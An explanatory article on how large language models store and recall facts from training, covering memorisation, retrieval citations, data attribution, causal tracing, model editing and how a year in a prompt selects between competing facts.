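# How large language models select and weigh training material for a query, and whether the selection can be inspected

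## What does a language model do with its training material when it gets a query?

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and computes how likely each item in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeating this step. Developers train the model by running it over a very large collection of text, the training corpus, and adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called weights, to improve its predictions. The weights stay fixed after training. The corpus stays on the developers' disks, and the model answers queries using only the weights unless someone has connected it to a search engine or a database.

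A person who asks which training material a model selected for an answer may therefore be asking which of its learned links (between an athlete and a sport, say) the model used for this query, or which documents produced those links, perhaps months earlier. Knowing what training does to the weights and how the model uses them to answer a query helps explain why these questions differ.

### What training leaves in the weights

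The items in the vocabulary are called tokens. During training the program reads a passage from the corpus and, at each position, gives a probability to every token that might follow. It then compares this with the token that does follow. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token: about 1.6 if that probability was 20%, about 0.1 if it was 90%. Calculus supplies, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of these models, write the simplest form of the update from one training sample $z$ as

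$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^{t} - \eta_t \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta^{t})$$

Here $\theta^t$ is the whole set of weights at step $t$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $\nabla_\theta$ is its slope with respect to each weight, and $\eta_t$ is a small step size. Suppose $z$ is a newspaper page with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays basketball". The update makes "basketball" slightly more probable after the first three words. Because the same weights serve every other text, it also shifts a great many other predictions by tiny amounts. Then the next page arrives and moves the same weights again. All that remains of the newspaper page is a nudge, added into a running total with no label on it. (Real training runs average the nudges from many pages before each step, so the mixing starts even earlier.)

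*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data anyone can download. The first stage, pretraining, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and similar text. The second used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and the third used another 50 or 100 billion to teach the models to handle long documents. Post-training then used example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems with checkable solutions. Every stage changed the same weights, so "training material" includes both forum posts collected by a crawler and dialogues constructed for training.

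A language model's weights are far too small to hold a copy of all its training text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the pretraining text of the smaller Olmo 3 model at 23.7 terabytes, counting four bytes per token. That model has about seven billion weights, which take up about 14 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, or roughly 1/1,700 of the size of the text. Their real capacity is probably lower still. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorised, and found that storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits, based on this and earlier work. At 3.6 bits, seven billion weights would hold about 3 gigabytes. This is a rough extrapolation,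 because the largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion weights. The 23.7 terabytes also overstates what the corpus contains, because ordinary text compresses well, but even tenfold compression would leave the corpus hundreds of times too big. A model can keep some passages word for word, but anything it retains from the rest takes the form of regularities that many texts share.

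### From three words to a probability

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, works through the unfinished sentence "Michael Jordan plays" as an idealised case in which each word is one token. To give a sense of scale, the dimensions below are those of M2, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. M2 has 229.9 billion weights, 62 layers and a vocabulary of 200,064 tokens (*The MiniMax-M2 Series*, 2026).

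The program first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, in M2 a list of 3,072 numbers. "Michael" gets the same list in every sentence. Each vector is the start of a residual stream, a running vector at that token's position to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts, and Barez and colleagues give the arithmetic (leaving out some rescaling steps) as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

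where $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$. Nothing gets overwritten. Each part reads the stream and adds something to it.

The first part, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of many parallel attention heads (48 per layer in M2). At each position, a head computes three vectors, called a "query", a "key" and a "value". This "query" is unrelated to the user's query. The head scores the query at one position against the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and copies in a mix of the values in those proportions. In Beckmann's example, a head at "Jordan" copies from the previous position the information that the first name is Michael.

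The second part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, processes each position separately. Its standard form is $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ compares the vector with thousands of patterns, the function $\sigma$ suppresses the weak matches, and $W_2$ adds a stored vector to the stream for each remaining pattern. At "Jordan", the first name and surname together match a pattern for the athlete, and the vector stored for that pattern adds "plays basketball". In a higher layer, another attention head carries that information to the last position, "plays". Beckmann simplifies by giving each concept its own unit, whereas real models spread a concept over many units, but the sequence of steps does not depend on this simplification.

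After the last layer the program needs only the vector at the final position. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the closing step as

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

LN rescales the final vector $h_L$. $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so it yields one score per token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. M2 produces 200,064 probabilities, and if training went well, "basketball" has one of the highest. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

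The calculation uses only three tokens and the weights, not any training documents. The program has no index linking each weight to the pages that changed it during training, and it doesn't score pages for relevance. Its attention scores are the closest thing to a ranking, but they rank positions in the text being processed.

The weights are also the same for every query, but the activations differ. Activations are the numbers that the program computes for one particular input, including the vectors in the residual stream. Changing "Michael" to "Barbara" leaves the weights as they are but changes the vectors at "Jordan" and "plays", and so changes the prediction. Beckmann compares weights and activations to the distinction philosophers draw between a belief held as a standing disposition and one that is currently active. The link from Jordan to basketball is in the weights even while the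 model is translating a recipe, but it becomes active only when the model gets a suitable input.

Some current models use only part of their weights for each token, but this does not select particular training documents. Each MLP layer in M2, a "mixture of experts" model, consists of 256 blocks, and a small routing component picks 8 of them for each token, so only 9.8 billion weights are used on a given token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the equivalent figures for an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, as 13 billion out of 47 billion, and points out that all 47 billion must still be in memory because the next token may need different blocks. Every text whose tokens passed through a block during training adjusted that block's weights, so a block does not correspond to any particular set of documents.

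### Text that comes back word for word

Verbatim memorisation is the closest a language model comes to looking something up. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, in which the weights store a piece of training text in some form, from extraction, in which the model reproduces that text in its output. Cooper and co-workers extracted the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, more than 300 pages, almost word for word from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The model did not open a file to do this, but went through the same cycle as for "Michael Jordan plays", and at each step the book's next token was a likely continuation.

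An output like that leaves no doubt that the book was in the corpus. Shorter matches prove much less. According to Cooper, the usual standard is at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a shorter run may be a common phrase, or the prompt may have supplied it. Barez and colleagues give a more ordinary example, a search for exact matches between a short biography of the singer Celine Dion and the training corpus. One match is the nine-word fragment "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The match shows that the wording exists somewhere in the corpus, but not whether the model produced it because of that page, a hundred similar pages or general patterns in biographical writing.

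### When the system does search

Many products, however, add a real search step. The retrieved text enters the model as additional tokens next to the question and goes through the same layers. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web search tool*, gives an example in which a user asks when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model issues the search query "claude shannon birth date", the search service returns a Wikipedia page, and the answer includes the page's address and an extract of up to 150 characters from the passage it cites. According to OpenAI's *Web search*, a developer can also request a list of every address the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations.

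Both companies let the model decide whether to search. According to Anthropic's guidance, Claude searches for news, prices and other information that changes, and answers directly when the request draws on established facts. So within one conversation, a chatbot may list web pages as sources for one answer but not for the next.

Even a complete list shows only which pages the model received, and the answer may still have come from the weights. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested this in *Cited but Unused*. They took a value, typically a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked again. If the model repeated the original value, it had drawn on its weights. Across six models with between 0.5 and 15 billion weights, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test. In the four larger models,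 89% to 100% of the claims that repeated the original value still carried a citation. The exact rates call for some caution because they can depend on the false value chosen. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was a few years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. The models are also small and date from 2024, but within one family the rate tended to rise with size, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear in larger models. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found a rate of a similar order of magnitude in other models. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven pointed to a passage the model had not used.

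Still, this problem is manageable, because Abbas and colleagues had five retrieved passages per question and could edit them and rerun the model within seconds. The equivalent experiment on training material would mean editing a corpus of trillions of tokens and retraining the model.

### Two senses of "selecting training material"

Researchers have treated these questions separately for some time. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes component attribution, which credits an output to parts of the model while it runs, from data attribution, which traces the output to training examples. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction and puts retrieved pages in a separate category.

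Suppose someone asks a model without search how long to boil an egg, and it answers that a hard-boiled egg takes about ten minutes. In the first sense, the selected material is whatever associations were active during the calculation. Perhaps a pattern for boiled eggs led straight to "ten minutes", or perhaps it led to the idea of a firm yolk and from there to a time. To inspect this selection, a researcher would have to find those patterns among the activations, then alter them to check that the answer changes as expected. In the second sense, the selected material is the cookery pages, forum threads and food-safety leaflets that gave the weights their present values. To inspect that selection, a researcher would have to estimate how the answer would differ if a given page had been missing from training, which is called the page's influence.

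A complete answer to one of these questions would not answer the other. Suppose one model was trained on British cookbooks and another on American recipe sites, and both learned a direct link from boiled eggs to ten minutes. A complete map of the active associations could look the same in both models, so it would not show which books or sites the link came from. Similarly, a complete list of influential pages might have a food-safety leaflet at the top, but it would not show whether the model had linked boiled eggs to a firm yolk before reaching ten minutes.

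The influential pages don't have to mention eggs, either. In an example from Barez and colleagues, the task was to translate a few English sentences about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. A method for estimating influence picked out a training text about a pop star's career, in alternating English and Chinese. The text didn't mention a dog or frisbee, but it involved translation, as the task did.

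The first kind of inspection requires the model's weights and the ability to run it. The second also requires the training corpus, which most developers keep private, including many who publish their weights. Ettinger and colleagues list Olmo, Marin, Apertus and LLM360's K2 as the fully open model families.

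## How does a query reach a stored fact?

In Beckmann's sketch of how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays", an MLP layer matched a pattern at "Jordan" and added a stored vector that made "basketball" likely. Since about 2020, researchers have been testing whether trained models work this way. They broadly do, at least for short factual statements, but the details differ between models, and one determined attempt to trace the lookup to individual neurons failed.

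### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading an MLP layer (also known as a feed-forward layer) as a long list of pairs: each pattern is a key, and the vector stored for it is its value. Leaving out constant terms, the layer's output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the current vector at one token position, $k_i$ is a key and $v_i$ is its value. The dot product $k_i \cdot x$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, so it is large when they point in similar directions. In the simplest version, $f$ turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones alone. (These keys and values are weights, unlike those in attention, which the model computes afresh from each text.)

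A toy layer with two-dimensional vectors shows how this arithmetic selects something. Suppose the first coordinate of $x$ is 1 if the first name is Michael, −1 if it is Barbara and 0 if there is no first name. The second coordinate is 1 if the surname is Jordan. Barbara Jordan was a US congresswoman, so the layer needs to tell the two people apart. Its values are also pairs of numbers: the first number favours "basketball" and the second favours "politics". (A real layer uses the same coordinates for input and output, but separate meanings make the toy easier to follow.)

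| Key | Value | Score for Michael Jordan, $x = (1, 1)$ | Score for Barbara Jordan, $x = (-1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1 = (2, 1)$ | $v_1 = (1, 0)$ | 3 | −1, set to 0 |
| $k_2 = (-2, 1)$ | $v_2 = (0, 1)$ | −1, set to 0 | 3 |
| $k_3 = (0, 1)$ | $v_3 = (0.5, 0.5)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Output | | $(3.5, 0.5)$ | $(0.5, 3.5)$ |

For Michael Jordan, the output is 3 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) + 1 × (0.5, 0.5) = (3.5, 0.5), so basketball scores higher. Changing the first coordinate of $x$ from 1 to −1 makes politics score higher, with the keys and values unchanged. The third key responds only to the surname and adds (0.5, 0.5) in both cases. With no first name, $x$ is (0, 1), each key scores 1, and the output is a tie at (1.5, 1.5).

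Geva and co-workers studied what real keys respond to in a model with 16 layers, 4,096 keys per layer and 247 million weights, trained on Wikipedia text. They picked 160 keys at random, found the 25 beginnings of training sentences that scored highest on each, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". One in the top layer responded to text about television shows, however it was worded. Lower layers mostly matched particular words, and upper layers mostly matched topics.

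The values were harder to interpret. For each one, the researchers compared the next word it favoured most with the word that followed in the key's highest-scoring training sentence. In the upper layers, the two agreed up to 3.5% of the time. This is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but it means that few memories are simple rules of the form "after this pattern, write that word".

A layer's output also usually combines many memories. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single memory in it. The toy case is misleading here because it has one clear match. A real layer adds up hundreds of partial matches, and the result may resemble none of them. Individual memories can still be informative. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as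 Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 paper, compares them favourably, as its title suggests, with the output of networks built to split activations into recognisable concepts.

### Several tokens, one athlete

When a model looks up a name, it should link "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" to basketball, but not "Michael Duncan." Neither the first name nor the last name is enough on its own, so some part of the model has to respond to the combination.

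In Beckmann's idealised version, the two parts of the name activate a single "Michael Jordan" feature, a direction in activation space that represents a recognisable concept. That feature then triggers everything stored under it, including "Chicago Bulls player" and "plays basketball". It would trigger a false association learned in training in the same way as a true one.

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) looked for this mechanism in Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights. They used prompts of the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football, and removed parts of the model to see which were necessary for the lookup. The first two attention layers were needed to copy the first name to the position of the surname. Five MLP layers then processed the combined name, and a linear formula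 could recover the sport from the resulting vector at that position. Almost everything else in the early layers was unnecessary for the lookup.

So far this matches the sketch, but the researchers could not work out what happened inside those five layers. The sport became gradually easier to recover from one layer to the next, and they could not pin the lookup on particular neurons or even on one layer. They mostly gave up on that part after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work. In hindsight they did not find this very surprising, because almost nothing about the name Tim Duncan suggests basketball. The model therefore has to store that pairing separately from all the others, and training does not reward storing it in a form that people can read.

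The single "Michael Jordan" feature may be a simplification. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) took the vector at the last token of a name, inserted it into an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model would write out the full name. They tried this at each step of the main route by which the model reached a fact about that person or thing. It worked at some step in only 12.9% of cases for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 9.1% for Qwen3 8B, although both models had answered all the factual questions correctly. The test may miss many representations of identity. If it doesn't, a model can often reach a fact about someone without first forming a state from which it could name them.

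### The three stages of recall

Besides doing a lookup at the subject's name, the model has to return the fact that the query asks for. Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), using queries such as "Beats Music is owned by". Here the subject is "Beats Music", the relation is "is owned by" and the attribute, or answer, is "Apple". They used about 1,200 queries for each of two models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion), and kept only queries that the model answered correctly.

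Recall begins when the model adds attributes of the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. The researchers translated this vector into its 50 highest-scoring vocabulary items at each layer. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured the share of the 50 that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off ten early MLP layers at that position in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention there reduced it by less than 30%.

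In a query like the one about Beats Music, this stage cannot depend on which attribute is requested. Attention draws only on the current and earlier tokens, so the vector at "Music" is the same whether the next words are "is owned by" or "was founded in". The model first loads a broad set of attributes and narrows them down to the one requested only in later steps.

Next, the relation reaches the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to chosen words over several neighbouring layers. Blocking the relation words cut the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject cut it by up to 60%, and this drop came from blocking attention in later layers. The last position therefore receives information about the relation before the critical information about the subject.

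Finally, with the relation already in place, the last position acts like a request for the matching attribute, which attention heads copy from the subject's vector. In 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, the final answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads do more than pass along whatever is most prominent there. In 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer, the researchers also found a head whose weights linked the subject to the answer. Some facts therefore seem to be stored at least partly in the attention weights, not only in the MLP layers.

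This evidence has weaknesses. Translating an intermediate layer's vector into vocabulary items only approximates its contents, particularly in early layers. Blocking attention in some layers doesn't remove information that earlier layers have already moved between positions. Still, the three stages have become the standard picture. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a closely related version "canonical" and describes later work mostly as refining it.

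### Causal tracing and the problem with editing

Part of the evidence for this picture came from an earlier paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a method called causal tracing. The method runs the same prompt three times. One prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every internal vector.
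2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" at the start, so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put one saved vector back in its place, and let the model continue from there.

If a single restored vector brings the answer back, it must carry information that the model needs. For a right answer $o$, the size of the effect is

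$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLP layers had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. These results fit the three stages well, with MLP layers supplying facts at the subject and attention moving them later.

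The researchers then tried to change a fact at the place that tracing had identified. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), alters the second matrix of one MLP layer. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes a key $k_*$ that represents "Space Needle" and searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". It then replaces the matrix $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

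$C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text, which helps limit damage to other facts, and $\Lambda$ is the correction needed to make $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. On a standard set of 10,000 test facts, the edited model gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time. This looked like strong confirmation of the tracing results, because editing the weights at the location that tracing identified changed the fact.

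In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the two results were connected. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, facts traced to a given layer should be easier to edit there than facts traced elsewhere. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, many of them to layers outside those that people usually edit, and then edited each fact at several layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. The results were similar when they tried erasing or strengthening facts.

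ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. This made the test hard for tracing to pass in one respect, because there was little variation to predict. But the high scores are also why the objection matters. If an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is no evidence that the fact was stored there before the edit.

Hase and colleagues still accept that the tracing results show that MLP layers matter at the subject's last token. They suggest that tracing finds where information is carried as the model runs, whereas an edit to another layer can override that information. Someone inspecting a model's selections therefore can't treat a successful intervention on its weights as proof that they have found the stored fact.

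Hochman and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the mismatch. They looked for the smallest set of layers that a name has to pass through before the model can answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's vectors through only a few chosen layers and gave the other layers vectors from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", Merkel's name did not have to pass through those other layers.

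On average, about five of the 32 layers in LLaMA 3.1 8B were enough to produce the answer, and about seven of the 36 in Qwen3 8B. The necessary layers were often not next to each other. In over 80% of cases, the researchers also found a second, usually deeper set of layers that could produce the same answer. If recall takes several necessary steps, an edit can succeed by changing any one of them. It is unclear whether models use the second set of layers in normal operation, because the experiment forced information through it.

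### Differences between models

Most of the early experiments used GPT-style models. Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated causal tracing on 17 models from several families in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), using 100 factual sentences per model. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP layers at the subject's last token had the largest effect, as in the earlier experiments. In Qwen models, early attention layers contributed more. Models that DeepSeek had made by further training Qwen or LLaMA models behaved like the family they came from.

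Choe and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with subjects only one token long. This suggests that the pattern doesn't arise because early attention has to assemble a name from its pieces before lookup can start. The team also compared the models' layer sizes, numbers of attention heads, types of attention and vocabularies, and none of these accounted for the difference.

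Two further tests gave conflicting results on the importance of attention. In the first, the researchers restored a clean vector but kept one component in its corrupted state. In the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, keeping the most important attention layer corrupted removed only 8% of the recovered effect, while keeping the most important MLP layer corrupted removed 84%. Choe and colleagues argue that this test underrates attention, because information can travel by another route when one is blocked. In the second test, they switched off five neighbouring layers of each type. Switching off early attention in the Qwen-based models caused a large drop in words related to the subject. Two models did not fit the family pattern, as a LLaMA model with 3 billion weights also depended on early attention and one of the Qwen-based DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results.

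There is therefore fairly good evidence that Qwen models need early attention for recall. The evidence that they store facts there is weaker, because damaging the MLP layers also disrupts recall badly. The two components may depend on each other. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found this in a different kind of model, one that fills in masked positions instead of writing strictly from left to right. On a measure of how far restoring a component brought back the right answer, the first attention layer scored 0.24 alone, the next eight MLP layers scored 0.78, and together they scored 0.94. These scores are consistent with the MLP layers looking up facts using what attention has just written at the subject.

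In principle, a transformer can select the right attribute with either an MLP or attention. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a mathematical construction for each, and the attention construction has no MLP. In one version of the attention construction, each relation has its own attention head, which attends to the subject when the query contains that relation and to the relation token otherwise. Experiments are needed to determine which mechanism a trained model uses, and findings from one model family may not apply to another.

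### What makes a stored fact relevant

In all these versions, a stored association becomes active because the numbers computed from the query match a pattern learned in training. In an MLP layer, the measure of relevance is the dot product between the current vector and a key, and in attention it is a similar score between the last position and the subject. Neither involves a separate check of whether the fact would help answer the question.

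In the athlete study, Nanda and colleagues found attention heads in Pythia that retrieved an athlete's sport even when the prompt asked for something else, because the name alone was enough to trigger them. Later work, including *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), describes recall as the sum of several separate mechanisms, so other contributions can presumably outweigh an unwanted sport before it reaches the answer. But a full list of the associations the query activated would still have to include that sport.

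The match also doesn't measure the quality of the source. A link learned from an encyclopedia and one learned from a joke are both stored as numbers in the weights. Reliable sources may have shaped those numbers more than unreliable ones did, but the formula for recall has no separate term for reliability. The texts that best match a key also need not be the ones that created it. The graduate students in Geva and colleagues' study looked at sentences that activated a finished model, so their work doesn't show which sentences changed its weights.

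The experiments also cover a narrow range of queries. Most use short English statements with a one-word answer, and keep only those that the model gets right, so they show little about how recall fails. The three-stage account also assumes one correct answer for each subject and relation. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) point out in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* that this does not hold for facts that change over time. Many ordinary requests don't ask for a single missing attribute of a named subject. For example, a good answer to whether someone should repair or replace a ten-year-old boiler would draw on prices, safety, energy use and the person's circumstances, and none of these experiments shows how a model combines them.

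## How does a detail in the query decide between competing facts?

"Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has several correct endings. Adding "In 2010" to the front makes the answer Real Madrid, and adding "In 2020" makes it Juventus. A model that has learned both facts has to use the year to choose between them. The three-stage account of recall doesn't include this step.

Niwa and colleagues call the year an "anchor" and treat the answer as a function of anchor, subject and relation:

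$$f(2010, \text{Ronaldo}, \text{played for}) = \text{Real Madrid}, \qquad f(2020, \text{Ronaldo}, \text{played for}) = \text{Juventus}$$

They then looked for the places in the model where the year has its effect. (The anchor is the date of the fact, not of any training document. A model may well have learned Ronaldo's 2010 club from a biography written in 2022.)

### Two prompts that differ only in the year

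The queries came from TempLAMA, a collection of dated facts from the public database Wikidata, and covered 2010 to 2020. Each query had the form "In [year], [subject] [relation]" and followed five completed examples about other years, subjects and relations. The four open models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Ministral 8B and a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained further.

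Most of the experiments compare two runs of the same prompt with only the year changed, such as 2010 and 2020 in a prompt about Ronaldo, so any difference between the runs must come from the year. The researchers kept a pair only if the model answered both versions correctly.

They mostly measured effects using the tokens' scores rather than their probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Real Madrid leads Juventus by 3 points in the 2010 run and trails by 3 in the 2020 run, a gap of 6 points between the runs. A change to the 2020 run that brings Real Madrid level with Juventus recovers half of that gap.

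### The route through the subject

In the first experiment, the researchers stopped one group of tokens at a time from attending to the year, across nine neighbouring layers, and measured the probability of the right answer. Blocking the subject's tokens lowered this probability in the early to middle layers. Blocking the last position had little effect in the early layers but lowered it from the middle layers onward. Blocking the relation words had much less effect. The order was the same in all four models, so information about the year seems to enter first at the subject's name and later at the last position.

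Next, they used activation patching, which moves vectors between runs as causal tracing does. They copied the vector at the last token of the subject's name from the 2010 run into the 2020 run. The score for the 2010 answer rose, the score for the 2020 answer fell, and the scores for the subject's answers in other years hardly changed. The effect peaked in the middle layers. By those layers, the vector at "Ronaldo" seems to favour Real Madrid over his other clubs.

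A simpler explanation is that the vector contains "2010" as a separate component, which later layers use to select the fact. To test this, the researchers estimated a generic year signal by averaging the difference between the 2010 and 2020 vectors over other subjects. They then added that average to Ronaldo's 2020 vector and blocked all other access to the year.

| Model | Gap recovered by the subject's own vector | Gap recovered by the generic year signal |
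|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Qwen | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Ministral | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | −0.01 |

With the invented gap of 6 points, Llama's own 2010 vector would shift the scores by about 2.2 points and the generic signal by about 0.5. The generic signal therefore recovers at most about a quarter of the patching effect, and the rest is specific to this combination of subject and year.

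The model still has to use the relation, because Ronaldo has a nationality and a birthplace as well as a club. In the third experiment, the researchers replaced "played for" with another relation of the same length, such as "was attending", and measured each head's attention from the last position to the subject's name. Changing the relation redistributed this attention among the heads far more than changing the year did, at every layer in all four models.

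A change in attention need not affect the answer, so the fourth experiment tested the effect of the heads that responded most to the relation. The researchers picked the top 10% of heads using four-fifths of the data. On the rest, they deleted only what these heads carried from the subject's name to the last position. This changed the model's top answer in about 63% of prompts for Llama, 52% for both Qwen and Ministral, and 67% for DeepSeek. Deleting the same contribution from randomly chosen heads of similar strength changed it in 8% to 12% of prompts.

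The figure was only 2% to 5% for heads whose attention to the subject changed with the year. This fits the patching result. If the year has already changed the vector at "Ronaldo", the later heads can attend to the same position in both runs and read different information from it. The fourth experiment is evidence about the relation rather than the year, and an undated fact might well give a similar result.

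### The route straight to the last position

The second route begins when the last position attends directly to the year. To isolate it, Niwa and colleagues copied what the attention heads at that position had picked up from the year in one run into the other run. This recovered between 0.37 and 0.49 of the gap. When they repeated the transfer with the MLP outputs at the last position held fixed, the recovery fell to 0.01 or less.

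So the signal that attention brings from the year barely favours either club by itself. The MLP layers turn it into a preference for Real Madrid in a band of upper layers. The first route settles much of the choice between clubs at the subject's name, before the model has processed "played for", while the second settles it at the end.

To see how the two routes combine, the researchers allowed attention to the year only from the subject's name, only from the last position, or only from both. In three models, the separate gains from the two routes added up to within 5% of the gain with both open. In the DeepSeek model, they fell 7% short. Together, the routes accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's full effect, depending on the model. The rest requires other tokens to attend to the year, and the study doesn't trace it further.

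Both routes helped in 73% to 82% of the queries that at least one route helped. Excluding very small gains lowers this to between 42% and 66%.

The balance depends partly on the relation. For the position someone held, the route through the subject supplied 64% to 75% of the combined gain. For membership of a sports team, as in the Ronaldo example, it supplied only 20% to 46%. For employers the share was about half, and for owners of companies and other things it was 14% to 34% in the three models with enough data. Facts that relied more on one route in one model also tended to do so in the others, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.82. The cause, which nobody has yet identified, may therefore lie in the facts, or in how people write about them, more than in the quirks of one model.

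When Niwa and colleagues removed the year from the subject's vectors, the direct route did not become stronger, so there is no clear sign that it compensates for losing the other route. This should make this kind of selection easier to inspect.

### Adding up separate contributions

*Summing Up the Facts*, the earlier paper that describes recall as a sum, tested 106 undated prompts covering ten relations, mainly on Pythia 2.8B. For "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads attend mostly to the subject and raise the scores of things connected with it, such as Italy and Rome. Others attend mostly to the relation and raise the scores of many countries, largely regardless of the subject. A third group does both, and the MLP layers at the last position also raise the scores of many countries.

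None of these contributions has to single out Italy, which ranks first because all of them raise its score. They also raise the scores of other answers, which is why the model ranked Albania second and Rome third.

The paper illustrates the principle with a program that has to recognise multiples of 6. It could memorise them, or it could start at −1.5, add 1 if the number is even and add 1 if it is a multiple of 3. Then 6 scores 0.5, while 4 and 9 both score −0.5. Neither test is sufficient, but the sum has the right sign for every number. (The paper does not measure how much each mechanism matters in the real model, and its line between types of head is somewhat arbitrary: a head counts as a subject head if over ten times as much of its effect comes from the subject as from the relation.)

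A year can't work in quite this way. Suppose the score of each club were a sum of three separate terms, one for the player, one for the relation and one for the year. The lead of Real Madrid over Juventus would then be

$$m = \Delta_{\text{player}} + \Delta_{\text{relation}} + \Delta_{\text{year}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference that one term makes between the two clubs. Going from 2010 to 2020 changes only $\Delta_{\text{year}}$, and by the same amount for every player. Ronaldo's move requires this change to be negative. But a player who went from Juventus to Real Madrid over the same years would require it to be positive, so a model of this kind could not get both players right. At some point, the year has to combine with the player before it can favour a club.

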